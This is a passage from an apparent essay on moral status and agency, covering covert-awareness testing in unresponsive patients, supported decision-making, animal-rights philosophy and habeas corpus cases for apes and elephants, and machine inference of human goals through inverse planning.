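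Some of the 241 patients were in what doctors call a minimally conscious state, in which a patient might follow a moving object with her eyes but not obey a command. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply that these patients made up about 101 of the 241 and about 32 of the 60 who passed. Of the other 140, who had seemed completely unaware, about 28 passed, or one in five. *Consensus on covert awareness* cites slightly lower pooled estimates of 14 to 17 percent for patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state.

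The 60 patients were younger than the others, with a median age of 30 rather than 45, and more of them had injuries from events such as car crashes. The share who passed varied from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another, partly because the centres used different methods and recruited different patients. Many patients had also survived for months or years and lived within reach of a specialist hospital. The overall rate of one in four therefore does not reliably predict the rate on any particular ward.

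MRI and EEG results also hardly agreed on which patients could follow commands. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the two methods measure different things.

### What a negative result is worth

The patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside provide a check on the tests, which detected this ability in only 38 percent of them.

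Suppose a doctor thinks that an unresponsive patient has an even chance of being able to follow commands. Out of 200 such patients, 100 can follow commands. If the test detects 38 of them and wrongly passes 5 of the other 100, 157 patients fail it, including 62 who can follow commands. Failing the test therefore lowers the chance that a patient can follow commands only from 50 percent to 39 percent.

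The result depends on the test's accuracy. In earlier studies by the same centres, 70 to 100 percent of healthy volunteers passed. The false-positive rates in this table come from the range Gorenshtein and colleagues found for EEG methods.

| Able patients who pass | Unable patients who pass | Chance of being able after passing | Chance of being able after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 5% | 88% | 39% |
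| 38% | 23% | 62% | 45% |
| 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

In every row, a patient who fails still has a substantial chance of being able to follow commands. A pass is more informative, but much less so when the false-positive rate is high.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the whole study. If the tests detected 38 percent of able patients and had no false positives, the 60 who passed would represent about 156 able patients. About 96 of the 181 who failed, more than half, would then be able patients too. If the tests detected 70 percent, only about 26 of the 181 would be. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. The bedside responders may be a misleading comparison, because someone who can squeeze a hand when asked may be unable to concentrate on an imaginary task for minutes. A patient whose only problem is movement might do as well as a healthy volunteer.

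Even a reliable fail would show only that the patient did not do the task. *From detection to decision*, a 2026 article on how doctors should interpret such tests, lists other explanations for a fail, including poor hearing or language comprehension, tiredness, sedatives and noise in the recording. It also warns that brain activity can change during a task even when someone does not fully understand the instructions, so a pass does not prove that she meant to obey.

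### Newer tests

In the Columbia study, patients in intensive care heard a tone through headphones. They had to keep trying to open and close their right hand to speed it up, and stop trying in order to slow it down. A computer changed the tone in response to their EEG, so they could hear whether they were succeeding. Arab 48's *بدون جراحة* (2026) ("Without surgery") reports that 13 of 41 unresponsive patients managed it, including all eight who had passed a separate test for covert command-following. Four of the 13 regained consciousness before they left hospital, compared with one of the other 28. Five recoveries are too few to show that the tone task reliably predicts who will wake up.

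Another approach measures blood flow in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the skull, using bedside equipment. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, eight of 23 unresponsive patients showed brain activity after a command to move. Eighteen of 19 healthy volunteers did too, which suggests that the method misses few people with uninjured brains. Patients who showed activity were more likely to follow commands within a week, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

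A team at the University of Bath led by Naomi du Bois reported a much higher figure. According to Levante-EMV's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) ("A new technology detects hidden consciousness in unresponsive patients"), 73.8 percent of the team's patients could reliably change their brain activity by imagining movements. Some of them had locked-in syndrome, in which a person is aware but almost completely paralysed, so the figure is not comparable with Bodien's. Gorenshtein and colleagues also tested their own version of the rule that the Bath team used to admit patients to training. Twenty-two percent of people who had received no command met this rule, but about 2 percent did when Gorenshtein and colleagues added a statistical check that the Bath team had reported separately.

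Because patients' alertness varies, doctors have good reason to test them more than once, but each test is another chance for a false positive. With one of the methods that Gorenshtein and colleagues examined, 14 percent of people who were given no command passed a single run, and 63 percent passed at least one of seven. With three methods, between 12 and 27 percent of comatose patients also passed without any command a day after a cardiac arrest. A wife in Tabitha Williams's position would need to know how often a test gives false positives before she relied on it.

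Hidden agency is therefore a serious possibility for many unresponsive patients, including many who fail a test. It helps much less with Theresa, since nobody knows how she could have followed a command. It is also a limited reply to the overlap argument, because an animal might have abilities it cannot show us.

### Sentience

A newborn and Sesha can both feel pain, whether or not they can plan. Basing moral status on sentience therefore protects them both without requiring anyone to predict their future or look for hidden thoughts. It doesn't protect all humans, because Theresa probably felt nothing and an early fetus probably feels nothing. It also requires protecting pigs, so anyone who holds this view has accepted the second response to the overlap argument.

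Sentience matters a great deal in the care of unresponsive patients. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, an article on people with disorders of consciousness, finds that clinicians assess these patients' pain inadequately and often undertreat it.

The capacity to feel pain does not by itself explain why it would be wrong to kill someone painlessly. Singer thinks that killing is normally worse when the victim sees herself as having a future and wants to live it. Newborns don't yet see themselves this way, and he has argued that parents and doctors should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. This argument is one reason many disabled people distrust his assurance that he doesn't want to lower any human's status. Someone who bases moral status on sentience can avoid Singer's conclusion by holding that death harms anyone who would have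 enjoyed the rest of her life, but this implies that death also harms a healthy pig.

### Freedom with support

The replies leave open how much control a person with limited agency should have over her own life. How much she can decide depends partly on the help she has. Most people need a doctor's explanation before they can choose between two operations, and nobody concludes that they are not agents.

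Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted by the General Assembly in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease, marrying or refusing an operation. Many legal systems had transferred this power to a guardian when a court judged someone unable to make decisions. Article 12 instead requires states to provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity.

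Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has to choose between two flats. With supported decision-making, a friend visits both with him, takes photographs to remind him of them, and explains the rent by showing how much money he would have left each week. The man then chooses a flat and signs the lease. With substituted decision-making, a guardian chooses a flat and signs for him. The guardian might pick the same flat, but the man would have lost control of the decision.

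The committee that monitors the Convention said in 2014 that states must replace all systems of substituted decision-making. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not on what they think is in her best interests. When Australia and Canada ratified the Convention, they had declared that they understood it to permit substituted decisions in some circumstances. Several countries have since moved towards the committee's position. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019, for example, largely replaced guardianship for disabled adults with supported decision-making.

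Critics of an absolute ban on substituted decisions, which are decisions made on another person's behalf, have two main objections. The first is that a person's will and her preferences can conflict, as when a woman in a manic episode insists on giving away savings she had always meant for her children. Some psychiatrists also warn that such a ban would leave people without treatment when they most need it. The second objection is that somebody has to decide for a patient in a deep coma. If that person guesses what the patient would have wanted, calling this support may hide who made the decision.

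Supporters sometimes make a decision for the person they are helping without realising it. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies a disabled person's hand while the person types. When researchers in the 1990s showed the helper and the typist different pictures without telling them that the pictures differed, the typed words named what the helper had seen. Like the people who questioned the horse Clever Hans, the helpers did not know that they were supplying the answers. This does not discredit support in general, but a supporter should check whether the person makes the same choice with someone else, or when the options come in a different order.

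When the doctor asked Tabitha Williams about Aaron's own wishes, she had to interpret his will and preferences, as the committee would want. The committee would object to the question about what would be best for him, although it is hard to see what else anyone could ask about a patient who had never expressed a wish. Brain recordings may eventually let some patients answer more directly. *Consensus on covert awareness* describes a study of 54 patients in which one answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining different activities. Deciding whether to go on living is much harder than answering a question about the past, so doctors would need to know that he understood the choice and gave the same answer on different days.

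People often know what a patient with dementia used to want, and it may differ from what she wants now. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed painting and peanut butter sandwiches, and turned the pages of her book at random. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any serious illness if she developed dementia. He thought doctors should respect it because she had signed it when she could still judge her life as a whole.

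Rebecca Dresser objected that following the document would sacrifice a contented woman to values she no longer had. Jaworska argued that Dworkin underestimated people with dementia. Many can no longer plan but still care about things, such as being useful to others, and feel that they would be wrong to stop caring. If Margo has values of this kind, she is still partly an agent, and her present wishes have some authority of their own. If she has only pleasures, Dworkin's case is stronger, though she still has an interest in enjoying them. Article 12 does not resolve the disagreement, because the will Margo wrote down and her current preferences are both hers.

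## The case for animals in philosophy and in court

An argument for protecting a newborn baby or a woman with advanced dementia will usually apply to some animals as well. Several philosophers welcome this result. Peter Singer and Tom Regan argue for it from what animals are like, while Evelyn Pluhar and Christine Korsgaard argue from what a rational agent has to accept. Lawyers have also asked American judges to release particular chimpanzees and elephants from captivity, so far without success.

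### Interests and inherent value

Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that people should give equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. He held that pain is as bad for a pig as equally intense pain is for a human, and that discounting it because it is a pig's is a prejudice much like racism. Equal consideration can lead to different treatment, because beings differ in their interests and in what harms them. A slap that would hurt a baby might hardly trouble a horse, and neither has an interest in voting.

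As a utilitarian, Singer judges acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being. Regan objected that this treats individuals as receptacles for pleasure and pain, with no value of their own. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and raises another that is just as contented, the total stays the same, so on this view the killing seems not to wrong the hen. Singer's main reply is that another animal cannot replace a being that sees itself as existing over time and wants to go on living, because the new animal's happiness does not satisfy the desire that the killing frustrates. This probably covers chimpanzees, since apes that keep a tool for later use seem to have some sense of a future. Singer accepts that it does not cover a goldfish that lives from moment to moment.

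Regan held that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, so nobody may harm one of them merely to benefit others. He concluded that people should abolish animal farming and animal experiments rather than make them more humane.

Critics test this equality with Regan's own example of a lifeboat that holds four humans and a dog and will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan thought it should be the dog, even if there were a million dogs. This seems to concede that dogs matter less, but he replied that equal value only requires people to count equal harms equally, and that death harms a dog less because it takes away fewer opportunities for satisfaction. His reply is consistent, but it makes mental abilities decisive whenever someone has to choose between lives, and it would also count against a human whose future held few satisfactions.

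### What an agent has to accept

In *Beyond Prejudice*, Pluhar starts from Gewirth's argument and asks why Albert makes his seven judgments, which a chimpanzee cannot make. Albert claims freedom and well-being because he wants things and cares whether he gets them. A chimpanzee also wants things and cares whether it gets them, even if it never asks whether its purposes are good. So Albert's reason for claiming rights seems to be a reason for granting them to the chimpanzee too.

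Gewirth's own method counts against this step. Albert could dismiss his strength as irrelevant by imagining that he had lost it, but he cannot dismiss his ability to reflect in the same way, because without it he would no longer be an agent and would not have to claim anything.

A defender of Pluhar could answer that Albert can plan for that situation. Suppose he learns that he will develop dementia. He will object now to anyone locking him in a cellar once he has it, because he expects to hate being there. If hating it is reason enough in his own case, he has to explain why it is not enough in a chimpanzee's. Albert might say that he objects only because the man in the cellar will be him. But he could give the same excuse for ignoring Brenda, so Pluhar's argument is no weaker than Gewirth's on this point.

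Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) without relying on Gewirth's proof. According to Kant, people who pursue their own good treat themselves as ends, meaning beings whose good gives everyone reasons to act. Korsgaard argues that much of what Albert pursues, such as food, warmth and relief from pain, is good for him because he is an animal, not because he can reason. So when he treats himself as an end, he values himself as a creature for whom things can be good or bad, and a chimpanzee is such a creature too. Only rational beings can make and obey moral laws, but these laws can also protect beings that cannot do either.

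Many Kantians would object that Albert's dinner matters because a rational being has chosen it, and that a chimpanzee never makes that kind of choice. Korsgaard can reply that Albert chooses his dinner because it is good for him, so it must have been good for him before he chose it. That is convincing, but it is less clear that pursuing his dinner commits Albert to the view that everyone has a reason to care whether he gets it. Korsgaard thinks it does because she holds that reasons are public from the beginning, and readers who doubt that will also doubt her conclusion about animals.

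The four arguments would give a chimpanzee and a goldfish the following:

| Argument | Chimpanzee | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Equal weight for its pain, and extra protection for its life if it wants to go on living | Equal weight for any pain it feels, but another fish could replace it |
| Regan | A right not to be harmed for the benefit of others | The same right only if it is the subject of a life, which is doubtful |
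| Pluhar | Rights to freedom and well-being, because it wants things | The same rights if it wants things, and none if it merely reacts |
| Korsgaard | The standing of an end in itself | The same standing if things can be good or bad from its own point of view |

### Whether animals have an interest in freedom

Suppose a goldfish lives in a large, clean tank with plenty of food and no predators. It is healthy and shows no sign of stress. Whether its owner still harms it by keeping it there depends on whether freedom matters to a fish apart from its effect on well-being.

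Alasdair Cochrane argued in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009) that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. Humans have this interest because they can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of how to live. Even a kind master therefore wrongs his slave, because he decides what she does with her life. Most animals cannot form such ideas, so captivity harms them only if it makes them suffer or deprives them of something they would enjoy. Cochrane allowed for possible exceptions, such as great apes and dolphins.

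Andreas Schmidt replied in *Why Animals Have an Interest in Freedom* (2015) that freedom can be very important to animals even if it is only a means to other things. Money is only a means too, but people want it before they know what they will spend it on. Similarly, a keeper cannot foresee everything a chimpanzee will want tomorrow, so the chimpanzee is better off with many options than with the few the keeper has thought of. This reply is stronger for animals whose wants are varied and hard to predict, so it gives a chimpanzee a good claim to space, company and choice, and a goldfish a much weaker one.

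In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Valéry Giroux challenged the link between liberty and autonomy. A being can want to go somewhere, and mind being stopped, without having a view about how to live. Toddlers are like this, and few people would say that locking one up is harmless as long as she doesn't suffer. Parents often restrict toddlers, but they are supposed to do so for the child's sake, whereas a zoo keeps an animal partly for its visitors.

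Cochrane could accept much of this, since an animal that keeps trying to get out of its cage is frustrated, and frustration reduces its well-being. The three philosophers would probably agree about a chimpanzee that spends the winter in a small indoor cage. They disagree mainly about an animal that has everything it wants in captivity. There is some evidence that animals value choice itself. In 1980 Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden reported that pigeons tended to prefer several keys to peck over only one, although the food was the same. Pigeons may prefer options because options usually lead to something useful, which would fit Schmidt's account better than Giroux's.

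### Acting on uncertain sentience

Fish illustrate the limits of the evidence on animal pain. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid into the lips of trout. The fish rocked from side to side, rubbed their lips on the gravel and took longer than other trout to start eating again. Sceptics argue that feeling pain requires a cerebral cortex, which fish lack. People who keep, catch or eat fish have to decide what to do before scientists resolve this dispute.

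Jonathan Birch proposed a procedure for such decisions in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). It has two main stages:

1. **Decide whether the animal is a sentience candidate.** It is one if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to design precautions. Birch counts octopuses, crabs and insects as candidates. If the evidence is weaker, the animal may be a priority for research instead.
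2. **Decide which precautions are proportionate.** Scientists describe the risks, but a panel of ordinary citizens recommends what to do about them, because the decision depends on values as well as facts. The panel asks whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than it needs to be, and consistent with its other recommendations.

A panel deciding whether restaurants should stun lobsters before boiling them would not need to agree on the probability that lobsters feel pain, whereas Sebo's multiplication rule and Beyleveld's needs calculus both require figures that nobody has. However, the panel's members would all be human, and many may enjoy eating lobster, which could bias their judgement. The consistency test offers some protection against this, since people who insist on anaesthetics for laboratory mice would have to explain why lobsters should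 get nothing.

The United Kingdom had already acted on a similar view. Birch led a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and Parliament then included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act also covers all vertebrates, including goldfish. It sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect these animals' welfare.

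Knutsson and Munthe explain why it is hard to derive particular duties from the possibility that an animal is sentient. If insects can suffer, nobody knows how badly, and there may be 10<sup>18</sup> or more of them alive at any time. A farmer who spares the insects on his crops may cause a population boom that leads to more suffering. Precautions also take time and money that could have helped animals that clearly can suffer, which Knutsson and Munthe call the price of precaution.

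Knutsson and Munthe therefore defend particular precautions mainly when they require little sacrifice. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood made his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments, which took a few extra minutes. Similarly, someone choosing between a silk tie and a synthetic one should probably buy the synthetic one. Knutsson and Munthe are less convinced by the proposal to replace lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there.

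For harder cases, Knutsson and Munthe rely on a decent person's attentiveness and caution. They leave open whether she would give up walking in the woods, where she might step on a snail, and admit that their approach gives less guidance than a rule would. Someone could notice the snails on a path and still step on them, although a person who really cared would probably avoid most of them. The approach complements Birch's, because people make many such choices that no citizens' panel will discuss.

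### Tommy and Happy

A writ of habeas corpus is a court order that requires whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has sought the writ for chimpanzees and elephants, arguing that they are autonomous. This criterion is closer to Gewirth's criterion of agency than to Singer's criterion of sentience.

Tommy was a chimpanzee who lived in a cage on a trailer lot in New York State. The group argued that he had a right to bodily liberty. *New York court rejects granting legal personhood to chimpanzees* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2014) reports that an appeals court rejected this claim in December 2014. The court reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2017, a different appeals court rejected petitions for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. That court called the group's intention "laudable" but found no precedent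 for the claim, according to Hajela's *Appeals court says chimpanzees don’t have rights of people*.

The case of Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, reached New York's highest court. She had lived in captivity since she was about a year old and had spent some 45 years at the zoo. Two companions had died, and the zoo kept her apart from Patty, its only other elephant, because the two did not get on. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted a court to send Happy to a sanctuary because she was autonomous and had a complex mind. It did not accuse the zoo of breaking any welfare law.

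In June 2022 the court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, wrote for the majority that nobody disputed the abilities of elephants, but that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". The disagreement was therefore over whether to accept Happy's claim rather than whether she had purposes. The majority also held that the writ leads to immediate release, whereas the petition only asked to move Happy from one form of captivity to another. It feared many more cases about farm animals, pets and laboratory animals, and thought any change should come from the legislature.

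Two judges dissented. Rowan Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person", because judges had used the writ for people whom the law treated as property or as having no legal existence of their own. In 1772 an English court used it to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica. Judges also used the writ to move children from one household to another, so Wilson did not see Happy's transfer to a sanctuary as an objection. He wanted a court to weigh her interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her. Jenny Rivera based her dissent on autonomy and, according to Newsday, called Happy's captivity "inherently unjust and inhumane".

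The majority called Wilson's comparison with enslaved people "odious". But he used it to show that judges had not always waited for legislators before using the writ, not to claim that Happy was like Sommersett in other respects. The majority itself accepted that the courts decide the writ's scope. Wilson's test is harder to defend, because a judge would have to put a value on an elephant's liberty with almost no guidance.

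The petition's use of autonomy was also open to criticism. Its experts called elephants autonomous because an internal mental process, rather than reflex alone, directs their behaviour. Cochrane sets a much higher standard, the ability to form and revise an idea of how to live. A rat that stops pressing a lever once it dislikes the food would arguably meet the experts' definition. The majority therefore had reason to ask which other animals the argument would cover, and mentioned dogs, cows, pigs and chickens. But uncertainty about chickens is a weak reason to reject a claim about elephants, and Regan would count it in the argument's favour that it might also help chickens.

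### American decisions since 2025

The Colorado case concerned Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project again based its argument on autonomy and submitted statements from seven biologists, who described the elephants' self-awareness, empathy and long memories. The trial judge had to assume that the group's factual claims were true, and on that basis accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. He still dismissed the case, partly because the state's habeas corpus law applies to "any person".

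In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court agreed unanimously, with six justices participating. Berkenkotter (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, wrote that legislators would have said so plainly if they had meant to include animals. She added that the right to the writ comes from being a person, not from passing a test of autonomy. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court had wrongly let the legislature limit a remedy that comes from common law, the body of law that judges develop through their decisions. That objection may be sound as constitutional history, but it would not have won the case, because the court said it would have rejected the claim under common law too.

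In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, a case about seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo, Ackerman (2025) held for the Michigan Court of Appeals that chimpanzees are not persons who can obtain a writ of habeas corpus. The court treated the animals as property and relied on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who cited the Book of Genesis for human dominion over other creatures. According to Legal Insurrection's *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*, Ackerman also wrote that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point".

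In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), with one dissent. Justice Elizabeth Welch questioned whether Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She also retold a story from the Nonhuman Rights Project's application about Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who had learned some sign language. When a researcher asked his name, Bruno signed "key out", and when the researcher replied that he had not understood, Bruno repeated the signs more clearly. The story is only an anecdote, but even if Bruno had simply learned which signs opened doors, his signing would be good evidence that he wanted to get out, which is all that Giroux's argument requires. The group filed its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) in August.

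In January 2026, Hawaii's appeals court ruled against elephants at the Honolulu Zoo in a six-page opinion, which the law blog Inverse Condemnation (2026) considered almost entirely unnecessary. Holt (2026), in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania's First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, describes an order that would have made a Pittsburgh zoo justify keeping five elephants if its motion to dismiss the case failed. The same judge granted the motion and dismissed the case on 12 February without stating her reasons (Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas, *Order of Court*, 2026). The Nonhuman Rights Project took the case to the Pennsylvania Superior Court in July with its *Brief of the Appellant* (2026).

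### Cecilia and Estrellita

Courts in South America have been more receptive. Cecilia was a chimpanzee who lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. An animal rights organisation sought habeas corpus for her, arguing that she had complex mental and social needs and that isolation was damaging her health. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted the writ and ordered the zoo to send Cecilia to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following year.

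Mauricio held that great apes are sentient beings and therefore have rights, although not human rights. She compared Cecilia's legal position to that of a child, who has rights but needs someone else to exercise them. She also relied on the Argentine constitution's protection of the environment and natural heritage, which belongs to the community. This second ground is weaker support for Cecilia herself because it would also protect things that aren't sentient, such as a glacier.

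Estrellita, a woolly monkey in Ecuador, had lived with a librarian for 18 years when the authorities seized her in 2019 because keeping a wild animal at home was illegal. She died in a zoo within weeks. Not yet knowing this, the librarian sought habeas corpus to get her back, arguing that Estrellita had become part of the family and needed the conditions she was used to. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court used the case to rule on animals' rights in general. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature, and the court relied on this, rather than on autonomy or family ties, to hold that wild animals have rights as part of nature. It also held that they have value as individuals.

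The court found that whoever took Estrellita from the forest had violated her rights, and so had the officials who moved her without considering what she needed after so long among people. The ruling does not depend on an animal's intelligence, so it could protect a wild fish as well as a monkey, though it is less helpful to a goldfish bred for aquariums.

These rulings have not started a consistent trend. Species Unite's *Pittsburgh Zoo elephant case will head to Pennsylvania Superior Court* also mentions Chucho, an Andean bear who won recognition in a Colombian court. But another court soon overturned that decision, and in 2020 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that habeas corpus was not available to him.

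### Whether only bearers of duties can hold rights

The New York court that rejected Tommy's case in 2014 relied on the claim that only beings that can bear duties hold rights, and the majority in Happy's case used it as a supporting reason. Michigan's appeals court used a version of it based on the social contract, in which people give up part of their natural liberty and agree to obey the law, an exchange chimpanzees cannot make. If the claim is right, discoveries about elephants' minds could help elephants only by showing that they can bear duties.

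Babies, like animals, cannot accept duties. DiFiore answered that the human species can accept them, whereas animals can do so neither "individually nor collectively". Wilson replied that social contract theory does not let some members of a species bind others without their consent. Jaquet's objection to arguments from membership of a rational kind also applies. If rights depend on bearing duties, it is unclear why other humans' ability to bear them should give a baby rights.

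In dissent, Welch also raises a historical objection, taken from a brief by Peter Singer and two other academics. Locke and Rousseau held that people have natural rights before any society forms, and that governments exist to protect those rights. Hobbes's view is closer to what the Michigan court needed, but the three academics point out that Hobbes recognised that his reasoning excludes many humans as well as animals. In any case, a bargain between Albert and Brenda could explain what they owe each other without showing that they owe nothing to anyone else.

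The claim may also rest on a confusion about how rights and duties fit together. Wilson cites the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who explained that if one person has a right that another stay off his land, the other has a duty to stay off it. Every right of this kind places a duty on the other party, not on the person who holds the right. For example, a baby's right to food gives her parents a duty to feed her but places no duty on her.

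Wilson goes too far when he infers that eagles must have rights because the law forbids killing them. The law also forbids slashing paintings, which have no rights. He needs cases in which the law protects an animal for its own sake. New York's ban on torturing animals is a plausible example, since it applies even to an animal's owner, but someone could still say that the ban's purpose is to protect public morals.

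A will theorist would deny Happy rights because she cannot control other people's duties, but would have to deny them to babies too. An interest theorist can give rights to both. This does not prove that Happy had a right to leave the Bronx Zoo, and the courts' other grounds, particularly the wording of Colorado's statute, do not depend on duties. But a legislature could create such a right without imposing duties on elephants. New York's legislators have allowed judges in divorce cases to consider the best interests of the family dog, even though dogs have no legal duties.

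## Whether a machine can recognise human purposes without human machinery

In the cases of Happy and Cecilia, human judges decided whether an animal's purposes gave it any rights. Kornai's question puts humans in the animals' position, because a powerful machine would have to work out what we want without a body like ours or the mirror neurons he thought humans rely on. Infants and people born without arms can recognise purposes in movements they have never made, so humans don't seem to depend on mirroring. Computer scientists have also written programs that infer goals without anything like mirror neurons.

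### Working back from actions to goals

A planning program starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning runs this reasoning backwards. The program takes each goal that someone might have, calculates how likely a sensible person with that goal would be to act as she did, and combines the result with how likely the goal was in the first place:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

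The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen her act. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program divides by the total to make the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose Albert is inside Brenda's house, and a program connected to her security camera assigns equal probability to two goals, the jewellery upstairs and the food in the kitchen. Albert takes a step towards the stairs. A burglar who wanted jewellery would take that step with a probability of 0.8. One who wanted food would take it with a probability of 0.3, to get round a table. Albert then takes a second step of the same kind.

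| Steps towards the stairs | Jewellery | Food | Probability that he wants jewellery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.32 / 0.365 = 0.88 |

A third such step would raise the probability to 0.95. Neither step proves anything alone, since a hungry burglar might take it too, but the evidence builds up quickly.

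The figures 0.8 and 0.3 would come from a map of the house and the assumption that people usually take efficient routes to what they want. One-year-olds seem to assume something similar, because they looked longer at a circle that kept jumping after the barrier had gone. Chris Baker and colleagues published a well-known version of the method in 2009. Orseau, McGill and Legg explain in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that Baker's team could infer people's intentions automatically by treating them as rational planners.

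A program that plans a route on Albert's behalf is, in a broad sense, simulating him, as a supporter of simulation could say. But it needs only a map and a way of comparing routes. It doesn't need legs or any use for jewellery, so this kind of simulation does not depend on the observer resembling the person it observes.

Inverse planning can still produce badly wrong results. The program assigns probabilities only to the goals on its list, so if Albert had broken in to rescue a cat from the bedroom, it would assign an 88 percent probability to his wanting the jewellery. It can also rely on a wrong assumption about what someone can do. If it assumed that an unresponsive patient could move, it would treat her stillness as evidence that she wanted to lie still.

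### Telling an agent from a device

Baker's method takes for granted that there is a goal to find. If a draught blew a leaf down Brenda's hall, the program would still have to decide whether the leaf wanted jewellery or food. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of explanation, drawing on Dennett's distinction between the physical and intentional stances. A "device" explanation is a rule that links what a thing encounters to what it does, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". An "agent" explanation gives the thing a goal and assumes that it usually picks the best available move. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then:

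P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>)

Each M is the probability of the observed behaviour under that kind of explanation, averaged over all the goals or rules the program considers.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. In the device explanations, its next move depended on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

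| What the triangle did | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by hundreds of millions to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, overwhelmingly |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 900 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent, by about 100,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to one |

The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because a simple rule about walls and empty squares was a poor explanation for such a long route to a balloon that was hard to reach. Neither a goal nor a simple rule explained the random path well, but the program could consider only those two explanations.

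In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The agent explanation won easily if it allowed for occasional changes of goal, but lost to the device explanation if it didn't. A machine whose model of people allowed only fixed goals could therefore mistake someone who changes her mind for a device.

Something can pass this test, or be predictable from Dennett's intentional stance, without being an agent in Gewirth's sense. Orseau and colleagues point out that even a network that simply reacts to each position in the board game Go may be easiest to describe as wanting to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

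The answer also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective, because it reflects what the observer already knows and how much it can compute. A machine that could predict people from their nerve cells as easily as we predict a falling stone from physics might not need to suppose that they want anything. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics, and argued that they would miss a real pattern if they did not also see us as having beliefs and desires. For example, they could predict every movement of a woman's fingers as she phoned the police without seeing that she would have run to a neighbour if the phone had been dead. A machine that had to plan around people would have a practical reason to notice such patterns.

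### Tests of reasoning about beliefs

What people do depends on what they believe as well as what they want. If Albert searches an empty drawer for jewellery, he probably thinks it is there, and a machine that ignored his mistake might conclude that he wants an empty drawer. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test the ability to recognise such mistakes, which is part of theory of mind. In a typical task, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally did not see the move will say that Sally will look in the basket.

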